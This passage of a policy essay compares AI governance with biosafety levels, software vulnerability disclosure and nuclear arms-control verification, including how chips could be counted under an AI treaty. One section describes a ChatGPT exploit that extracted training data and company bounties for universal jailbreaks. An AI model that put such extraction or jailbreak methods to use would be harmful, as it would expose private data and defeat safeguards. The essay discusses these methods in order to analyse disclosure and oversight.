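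The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how far the policy has moved from measurement. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the current definition, the company asks whether it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, due partly to automation. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth in one year, the same as two normal years.

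Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two statements the company made on consecutive days in November 2026. In a technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold as a company, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner rightly notes that both statements can be true. But the second is like a laboratory declaring a biosafety level 4 hazard because of a virus it expects to make next year. That may be prudent, since strong security takes a long time to build, but it depends on a forecast that outsiders can hardly check.

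On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could catch up. This looks like the kind of pause the 2023 safety levels were meant to trigger automatically. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the company's recent steps voluntary and still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

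Manheim's concern about audiences applies to the name. Anyone who hears "AI Safety Level 3" and thinks of a tuberculosis laboratory might wrongly assume that an outside agency had set the level and that decades of experience had shown the precautions to work. Anthropic qualified the comparison with "loosely" in the text and explained the main disanalogy, but far more people will have seen the label than the explanation.

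### Differences that have expired

Several of Manheim's claims about standards, reporting and law were reasonable in 2024 and are now out of date.

| Manheim's claim in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It is unclear what companies should report | Partly out of date: California and the EU define serious incidents, but mostly leave out near misses |
| No body receives reports | Out of date: a California state office and the EU's AI Office do |
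| Nobody has to follow safety standards | Partly out of date: California, New York and the EU have adopted rules requiring published safety frameworks, but companies decide much of what goes in them |
| Norms in the field oppose such standards | Partly out of date: at least a dozen companies have adopted frameworks |
| Safeguards are insufficient for the systems companies are trying to build | Still true, as Anthropic's own account of the higher levels suggests |
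| No international law bans dangerous AI | Still true, though the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents |

Manheim's contrast is also weaker than it looks on the biological side. Unlike the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, the American biosafety manual is advisory. The National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* records a workshop on revising the manual, where one of the manual's editors stressed that it remained guidance in the United States, though it had served as a basis for regulations elsewhere. Manheim acknowledged that some requirements were weak and that researchers often ignored them.

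A microbiologist who breaks the rules may catch the disease, but an AI researcher who skips a test still faces no comparable personal danger. New laws can create penalties, but they can't give AI researchers the microbiologist's motive of protecting their own health.

The differences that no longer hold were all institutional, and people can change institutions within a couple of years. Borrowing the idea of safety levels seems to have helped them do so. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A critic who rejected safety levels in 2023 because AI lacked biology's standards would have been opposing something that helped produce AI standards. However, the practice that spread was publishing thresholds and safeguards, which owes little to microbiology. It has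 outlasted the numbered safety levels at Anthropic, the company that introduced them.

Differences between biosafety levels and AI safety levels can also grow. In 2023 Anthropic could say with some confidence that Claude 2 was below ASL-3. By February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The difference between measuring microbes and measuring models had grown while the difference in reporting rules was shrinking, so anyone who cites Manheim's list today needs to check each entry separately.

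## From software vulnerability disclosure to biology and AI research

AI researchers took many of their ideas about publishing from computer security, although AI companies took their safety levels from biology. Computer security experts expect anyone who finds a dangerous flaw to publish it eventually. This practice makes software safer under conditions that often don't hold in biology and in parts of AI research. By the end of 2026, those conditions were becoming less reliable in computer security too.

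### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially written message lets a stranger take control of a web server. Under coordinated disclosure, she first reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the server's software. They then write a fix, called a patch, during an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret. When the patch is ready, the maintainers release it and the researcher publishes what she found.

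She usually sets a deadline, because companies without one have often left flaws unfixed. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports, normally waits 45 days before publishing. Project Zero, a team at Google that hunts for flaws, gives a company 90 days to release a patch. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. If the company misses the deadline, the team normally publishes anyway.

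Publishing a vulnerability helps attackers, since many computers will still lack the patch. But it also lets administrators see why they should install the patch quickly, outsiders check that it works, and other programmers learn of a mistake they may have made themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* why disclosing software vulnerabilities tends to favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw independently, in which case keeping it secret only withholds it from defenders.

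In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of software security, where flaws can be patched, but locks had no equivalent of a patch. He acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand in each building.

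### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe turn this contrast into a general framework. Whether publishing a piece of research prevents more misuse than it causes depends mainly on these questions:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from each other?
- Could they understand it and put it to use?
- Would defenders have known already, and how many more people would work on a defence after publication?
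- Is an effective defence possible?
- How hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a discovery but could not have made it. A government with its own experts may gain little from a paper that would be very useful to a small criminal group. So showing that the most capable attacker already knows about a discovery isn't enough to justify publishing it.

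The framework also rules out a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Each group could say this about the others, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

Their main example is GPT-2, a program that writes text. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's critics also made comparisons with computer security. Two master's students who built and released their own version pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

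Neither side had shown that a month or a year would give anyone time to fix anything. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, the vulnerability they exploited was that people recognise each other by voice. Nobody can patch that, and few people would want to stop relying on it. Software that detects fakes might help, but "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced another text generator, Grover, reported that the fakes that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards. An attacker with a copy of the detector could use it to select those fakes.

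Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, and they reason from how AI misuse works rather than from a count of attacks. The release of GPT-2 provides little evidence for or against their conclusion. OpenAI delayed releasing the full model until November 2019 and reported no strong evidence of misuse, but the delay may have prevented misuse or may have been unnecessary.

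### Biology and the missing patch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue that biosecurity rules deal badly with such hazards because the rules were designed mostly to guard materials. A laboratory that locks up a virus and counts the vials still can't recall a published paper.

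They recommend that scientists consider the hazard before doing the work, weigh how much the results would help good and bad actors, and release information in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. The advice is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's, and it sometimes leads to something like coordinated disclosure. In 2013, researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it. The sequence became public after later tests showed that an existing antitoxin, in effect the patch, did work.

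The dispute over bird flu was harder. In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team each submitted a paper on making the H5N1 virus spread through the air between mammals. This research led to the voluntary pause of January 2012. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although doctors may have missed many mild cases. In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Health officials and scientists who needed those details would receive them privately.

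In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by influenza experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously on the American paper and by 12 votes to 6 on the Dutch one. The Dutch government required the Dutch team to get an export licence before sending its paper abroad. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

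Supporters of publication argued that the findings would help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that nature might produce such a virus anyway. Opponents thought that the methods would help a hostile state or group much more than they would help anyone trying to stop a pandemic. Both arguments concern real benefits and harms, but the practice of disclosing software vulnerabilities doesn't give much support to either.

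A researcher who finds a software flaw can report it to whoever maintains the software. The H5N1 details had no such obvious recipient, because the people who could use them were scattered across health ministries and laboratories in many countries, including poor countries where the virus was circulating. The US government looked for a lawful and practical way to give the details only to these people but did not find one in time, which was one reason the board's original plan failed. Without a private channel, the remaining options were to publish everything or to withhold the details from the people who needed them for defense too.

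The remedy was also slow. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, scientists identified the virus in April, and vaccine began reaching Americans in October, around the peak of the country's second wave. That was fast for a vaccine, but a delay that would be an annoyance in software can lead to many thousands of deaths in a pandemic.

The strongest argument for publication was that few people had the skill and equipment to repeat the work. This limits the damage from a paper, but it also weakens the claim that attackers would have made the discovery anyway. No one is known to have misused the papers, but attacks of this kind are very rare with or without such papers, so we can't judge from this whether the board was right to change its mind.

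### Flaws in AI products

A paper that gives people a new ability is different from a flaw in a product that a company already sells, such as a chatbot. Coordinated disclosure should transfer well to chatbot flaws because the company can receive a report and, as with AI incidents, one fix can reach every user.

In an early case in 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, following the software timetable. The researchers warned that blocking the request would stop one exploit without fixing the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorised the text. A software patch usually removes the flaw itself, whereas a patch to an AI model often blocks only the known way of triggering it.

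*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed adapting the software disclosure system in three ways. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of harm, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A shared body would pass each report to everyone it might affect, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

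AI companies have adopted parts of software vulnerability disclosure. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get past its safeguards on many dangerous questions. OpenAI offered the same amount in July 2025 for one that defeated its biological safeguards. Google started a separate reward scheme for AI flaws that October but excluded jailbreaks, which it preferred to collect through the feedback buttons in its products.

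OpenAI also required participants in its scheme to sign a confidentiality agreement covering everything they found. This may be sensible when the finding is a way to get a model's help with a biological weapon. But the company then receives a private report without the deadline that gives it a reason to act, and other companies may never hear about a trick that works on their models.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for models that anyone can download, because attackers and people who have built products on a model can keep using the old version after the developer releases a safer one. Lock makers have the same problem with locks already installed, whereas a website's operator can fix a flaw for all users at once.

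### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Coordinated disclosure recently faced a hard test in software itself. Security researchers had privately told the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, about two critical flaws. At least one let a stranger run commands on a server without a password.

The researchers and maintainers had agreed to publish on Thursday 22 October. The embargo broke on Tuesday, when screenshots of an attack tool spread on social media and a security company publicly confirmed the flaws. PHP's maintainers released the patches on Wednesday, a day early. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, judged that the leaks were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to decide what to do. People kept sharing one setting as a fix and didn't mention the real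 stopgap.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the leaked screenshots appeared. Either an attacker had found a flaw independently or details had leaked earlier than anyone noticed, and both possibilities count against long embargoes.

The fix was late as well. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about one of the flaws since 2024 but had stalled on fixing it. Deadlines exist to prevent this kind of delay. The patch then had to reach the servers, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version, and how to tell whether they had it.

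Even so, the embargo had been useful. The researchers had told the maintainers first, so patches were ready when the vulnerability became public. Arghire reported that attackers became active on a large scale shortly after the release, but by then administrators had a patch to install.

### The restricted cryptographic findings

Six weeks later, two AI companies withheld discoveries without setting a publication date. In a joint statement on 2 December, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography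 that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and restricted access to the findings. They were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The US standards institute, NIST, has already approved replacements, called "post-quantum" methods, that are designed to resist future quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect these methods. But organisations have to replace the old methods in a vast number of systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several years for their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The new methods also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

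Anthropic handled a less dangerous discovery differently. On 16 November it gave several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, and published them two weeks later. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that using the new attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. Anthropic could therefore publish without endangering anyone's data. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports treating the two discoveries differently, because the lattice results posed much less danger to systems in use.

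Secrecy about the more serious findings has drawbacks too. No official statement named the affected methods, so outsiders tried to work them out. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) describes a respected programmer who inferred the likely target from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance, and a well-known security expert who repeated what a source had told him. Soghoian fears that the resulting panic will push organisations to rush an upgrade that breaks important systems. Part of this problem may be unavoidable, because any advice about what to replace also helps a skilled attacker work out where to look.

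The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts careful disclosure when defenders need time but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many capable people have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in the field, and the history of US export controls gives it some support. The United States began restricting exports of cryptography as a munition in 1954 and had dropped most of the controls by 2000, after the software had spread anyway.

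Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their own defence, and they agree with her about research, but their position on publication matches hers less closely. She credits open scrutiny for the strength of modern cryptography. That scrutiny requires other people to see the work eventually, and the companies have not said when that will happen. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping to develop new attacks, which could hinder outside cryptographers who test systems for a living.

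The US government may want to go further. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei also reported that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the research. The risk of theft is a better argument for a pause than the hope that nobody else will make the same discovery, because research that hasn't been done can't be stolen. It is also an argument for better security at the companies, which would let them keep looking for weaknesses.

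### Borrowing from a field that has changed

The table compares these cases on the conditions that matter most.

| | Typical software flaw | H5N1 papers | Flaw in an online chatbot | Restricted cryptographic findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can fix it | Yes, the maintainers | No single party | Often only the known trick | Yes, replacements exist |
| The fix spreads quickly | Usually | No, vaccines take months | Yes | No, it can take years |
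| Attackers would probably find it anyway | Often | Very few could | Often | Perhaps some states |
| Publication | After the patch | In full, after months of dispute | Varies by company | No date given |

The difference between the first and last columns is mostly a difference within computer security, broadly defined. Publication practice in the field was never uniform, but until recently someone drawing the analogy could treat the first column as the normal case. Now, anyone who argues that AI researchers should publish because security researchers do has to specify which security researchers they mean.

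AI is also changing the first column, and the changes don't all favour the same disclosure policy. If attackers can find flaws with AI, a secret flaw is less likely to stay secret, which favours short embargoes. But attackers can also study a patch to learn what it repairs, and AI should make this faster, so the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing a patch become more dangerous. AI can help maintainers write patches too, but it is much less help to an operator who doesn't know that a server runs PHP. As the laws on AI incidents showed, differences between AI and biology can disappear. The facts about a source domain that made its strategy worth copying can change too.

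The 90-day deadline that people borrowed from software disclosure suited software companies at a particular time. An AI company that can change its chatbot within a day may need a much shorter one. A biologist may need to wait for a vaccine that never arrives, so no fixed deadline makes sense. It is more useful to ask before the experiment who could act on the result.

The part of the older practice most worth keeping is the deadline's effect on whoever holds the secret. Anthropic and OpenAI could recreate that effect by setting a date for cryptographers outside the companies and the government to review whether the findings still need protection. Mid-2027 would be an obvious choice, because both companies expect to have replaced their own vulnerable systems by then. Many other organisations will still be exposed, so the reviewers might well decide to wait longer, but the companies would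 have to give them reasons.

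## From nuclear control to AI

A company can withhold a discovery on its own, but limiting how powerful AI systems become would require rival states to cooperate. People who propose such limits borrow mostly from the control of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four problem areas, and the table gives one lesson from each.

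| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | A lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a new technology early | The years around the first atomic bomb | Soviet spies got into the bomb project, so developers should not count on secrecy to buy time for safety research |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Rival states might deter each other from seeking dominance through AI |
| Treaties and institutions | Inspections and arms control treaties | Inspectors could check the hardware that trains AI |
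| Safety rules at home | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance |

Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for any of this to help. Hatz replies that authors also use the comparison to supply concepts, warnings and bolder options, and that none of these uses requires the two to be closely similar.

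She is right about concepts. Nuclear strategists described the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm another. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, combined this idea with features of patent races to model competition over AI. In their model, investing in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Whether that is true depends on the model's assumptions about AI developers, not on facts about nuclear weapons.

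Nuclear history can justify considering bolder options for AI even if the two technologies have less in common. If governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss, though this gives no reason to expect it to work.

Hatz requires too little of warnings. A warning based on a past failure is also an argument from analogy, since it infers that a similar plan will fail again. If a nuclear plan failed for reasons peculiar to 1946, we can learn nothing about AI from its failure. The warning applies to AI only if the cause of the failure is present there too, just as a successful strategy transfers only if the cause of its success is present.

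Hatz also left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations for AI. This was sensible in a review of lessons, but it favoured authors who had already found nuclear history useful. The review is good evidence of how people use the comparison, but weak evidence that it improves policy.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, known as safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they work.

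Each government declares which facilities hold nuclear material and reports how much is in each. Inspectors check these reports by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. They typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon, and they make some visits at random times. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has disturbed the stored material.

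The agency calls the amount of missing material that would matter a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains an explosion, it is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium. Baker notes that critics think a weapon could be made with between an eighth and a half as much.

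Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A government that wants 8 kg could empty four cans and fill them with something else. If inspectors pick cans at random, then

$$\text{chance of missing the theft} \approx (1 - f)^d$$

where f is the share of cans they check and d is the number of emptied cans. Checking 88 of the 200 gives (1 − 0.44)⁴, or about 10%, so they would catch the theft about 90% of the time. Baker reports that the agency aims for 90–95% with the most sensitive material.

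The government could instead take 40 grams from every can. Inspectors could then detect the theft by measuring any can, but only with an instrument sensitive enough to detect a 2% loss. They therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers and sensitive measurements of a smaller random sample.

This system has worked well at the sites governments declare. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the safeguards did not reveal. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

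The negotiators did not design the original safeguards to find secret sites, partly because they assumed intelligence agencies would find them. After Iraq, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to many more places. More than half of the states concerned had adopted it by 2023, but inspectors still rely on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. The IAEA's safeguards glossary says that absolute assurance is not possible.

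An "IAEA for AI" would be based on an agency whose methods are strong for checking declared nuclear material but weaker for finding what governments hide.

### Counting chips

In most of these proposals, advanced chips take the place of plutonium and enriched uranium. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) reject most of the nuclear analogy but accept this part, because both a bomb and a large AI model require scarce physical inputs.

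Baker argues that governments could verify a treaty on large training runs if they prepared for it. Chips would carry built-in mechanisms, such as a log that shows if anyone has tampered with it, and inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that the mechanisms were intact. He then compares the likely obstacles with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame:

- *Secrecy.* Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are or let inspectors near them. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.
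- *Cost.* The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about the same or less.
- *Lack of precedent.* The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and governments of the time would have considered unannounced inspections a violation of their sovereignty.

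Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data, and on governments setting up a limited system early so that they can expand it later. He did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, but he is open about these conditions.

In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Many proposals and laws apply to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or calculations. If one chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, a run of that size would keep about 32,000 chips busy for 90 days. If a country has declared a million chips and secretly moves 32,000 of them, inspectors who ask to see 72 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. In the plutonium store, they had to check 88 of the 200 cans for the same chance, because a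 cheat needed to take only four cans rather than thousands of chips.

However, a chip may be used in a banned training run without leaving its declared rack, whereas plutonium can't be used in a bomb while it stays in its declared container. Inspectors who only count chips will miss such a run. Baker's proposal needs the logs so that inspectors can also check what the chips have been doing.

Sastry and colleagues, who wrote one of the main works on governing AI through computing power, point out two further limits, according to Hatz. One is that chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that inspectors depend heavily on radioactivity, because nuclear materials have distinctive signatures and a routine inspection can pick up even tiny traces of secret work. A chip leaves no similar trace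 in a building after it is removed. This matters most for undeclared sites, where the IAEA's record is already weakest.

The other limit is that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them, whereas someone who steals a bomb has only that bomb. Klyman and Piliero add that once a company has released a model openly, little can stop it from spreading. Inspecting chips can therefore help control who trains a powerful model, but not who has one afterwards.

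Sastry and colleagues respond to these limits by borrowing only the logic of controlling inputs from the nuclear system. That is a reasonable choice, and it means the case for chip controls has to rest on facts about chips.

### A threshold that keeps falling

One of those facts seemed less certain after December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

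Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used, and that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's law on frontier AI. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

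The same assumptions as before show what a lower threshold would mean for inspectors.

| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Random checks, out of a million declared chips, for a 90% chance of noticing that this many are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 72 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 720 |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 7,200 |

Even 7,200 checks might be affordable, and declared chips remain fairly easy to check as the threshold falls. The bigger difficulty, as the middle column shows, is that undeclared chips become much easier to hide. A secret site with 32,000 chips needs a very large building and a lot of electricity, while 320 chips would fit in an ordinary server room.

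The amount of plutonium that counts as a "significant quantity" is also disputed, but physics sets a minimum for a bomb. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI anywhere near current practice. Baker wrote in 2023 that a threshold should ideally change as better methods reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs. A treaty would therefore need a quick way to lower its thresholds, and governments would have to keep using it.

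backslashN (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One of them, Plan A, would publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors already monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If smaller clusters can also use the methods, publishing them helps people whom inspectors are not monitoring.

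Another user replied that McCandlish's claim covered only *most* of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. The user supposed that one of the stronger models, Claude Fable 5, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods had since become about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. These numbers are guesses, but the user was right to focus on the computing needed to reach a dangerous capability, because that is what matters for a treaty. The average Claude model may need much less. But if the guesses are right, another threefold improvement would put a model as capable as Fable 5 below the threshold.

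Other proposals avoid setting a limit for each training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide all their computing between tasks such as serving customers, safety research and capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Independent auditors would check the figures, and companies would move computing away from capabilities research. Auditors would not need to know how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, but they would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and companies would have a reason to describe it as something else.

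OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. Loss is a closer measure of ability than a count of operations, but it does not reflect the later training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The developer also has to supply the figure, whereas inspectors can count chips themselves.

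Kaplan's disclosure does not undermine Baker's case as it applies to the very largest training runs, but it weakens the hope that inspectors who watch those runs will see everything dangerous.

### Inspecting the strongest states

A more basic problem with "an IAEA for AI" is that writers on AI tend to mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. Panda (2026) distinguishes them in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay written with James McKeon. The IAEA inspects a country's civilian programme to confirm that it is civilian, while in arms control, rival states check each other's weapons under rules they have negotiated.

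The IAEA has only a small role in the countries with the largest arsenals. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that in the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, the agency applies safeguards at "selected facilities" under voluntary agreements. The five include the United States and China, which also lead the world in AI. An AI agency closely modelled on the IAEA would therefore inspect most countries thoroughly but carry out only limited inspections in the two most likely to train a dangerous model.

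The better precedent for a deal between them is the series of treaties between Washington and Moscow. Baker found that neither side is widely thought to have kept far more long-range weapons than these treaties allowed. Under the three treaties with extensive inspections, the only alleged serious secret violation was a Russian missile that the United States said broke a ban on intermediate-range weapons. This record is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether inspectors would have caught large-scale cheating, because neither side seems to have tried it.

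*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses the failed negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the Americans asked for seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections. Both numbers were political judgements, not seismological ones, about how much doubt a government could live with and how much spying it would accept in return.

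Daley applies this to AI by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and special hardware could prove how chips were used without revealing the training method. But the more closely inspectors look, the more they may learn about the other side's secrets. Better software for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also let each side infer more from what it sees. If the governments limit what inspectors see to protect secrets, doubts remain, and opponents at home can use those doubts to demand more inspections.

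Nobody has tested this argument about how negotiations might develop. If engineers succeed at the first of Baker's preparations, checking chips without exposing data, inspectors could see more without a government having to reveal as much. Governments would still have to decide how many unexplained discrepancies to accept. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, both domestic and international, and they expect the same for AI.

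Daley's imagined agreement also assumes that both sides would rather both have warning than keep a chance to surprise the other. If a country thinks a large lead would give it a lasting monopoly, it has no reason to take part, however good the inspections are.

### International ownership

Inspection leaves dangerous facilities under their owners' control. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, was much more radical. It proposed that an international authority control the raw materials for atomic energy and be the only body allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear work.

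The plan grew out of an American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which doubted that inspectors could police a world full of national nuclear plants. If the authority alone could run such plants, inspectors would not have to work out what a national plant was for, because any national plant would be a violation. An undeclared chemical plant with recognisable equipment is suspicious for a similar reason.

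The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which required it to accept controls first, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote a detailed history of the plan for people working on AI, also blame the growing hostility between the two countries, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and American domestic politics.

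Zaidi and Dafoe still find some encouragement in the fact that, between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. The shock of the bomb and the sense of crisis lent respectability to proposals that would normally have sounded naive. Zaidi and Dafoe infer that another powerful technology could create a similar opportunity. They also warn that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. They acknowledge that they are reasoning from a single case with a possibly biased historical record.

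The window is easy to overrate, because governments discussed international control but did not adopt it. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay on regulating AI, the historian Röhrlich points out that the first international nuclear authority, the much weaker IAEA, was founded more than a decade after the war ended. She also thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

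The warning about dominance transfers well. A state that is behind will resist a deal that keeps it behind, and this is probably as true of chips as of uranium. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the NPT, which they think became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be. They may be right, but some people fear that one country will gain a decisive lead before such a balance exists.

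International ownership is harder for AI than it was for atomic energy, partly because private companies own most of the leading AI systems and the data centres that train them. In 1946 the American government owned the bomb project and could offer to hand it over. A government today would first have to take over or buy the AI systems and data centres. Those data centres also serve hundreds of millions of customers, whereas hardly anyone in 1946 depended on a nuclear plant.

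### Deterrence

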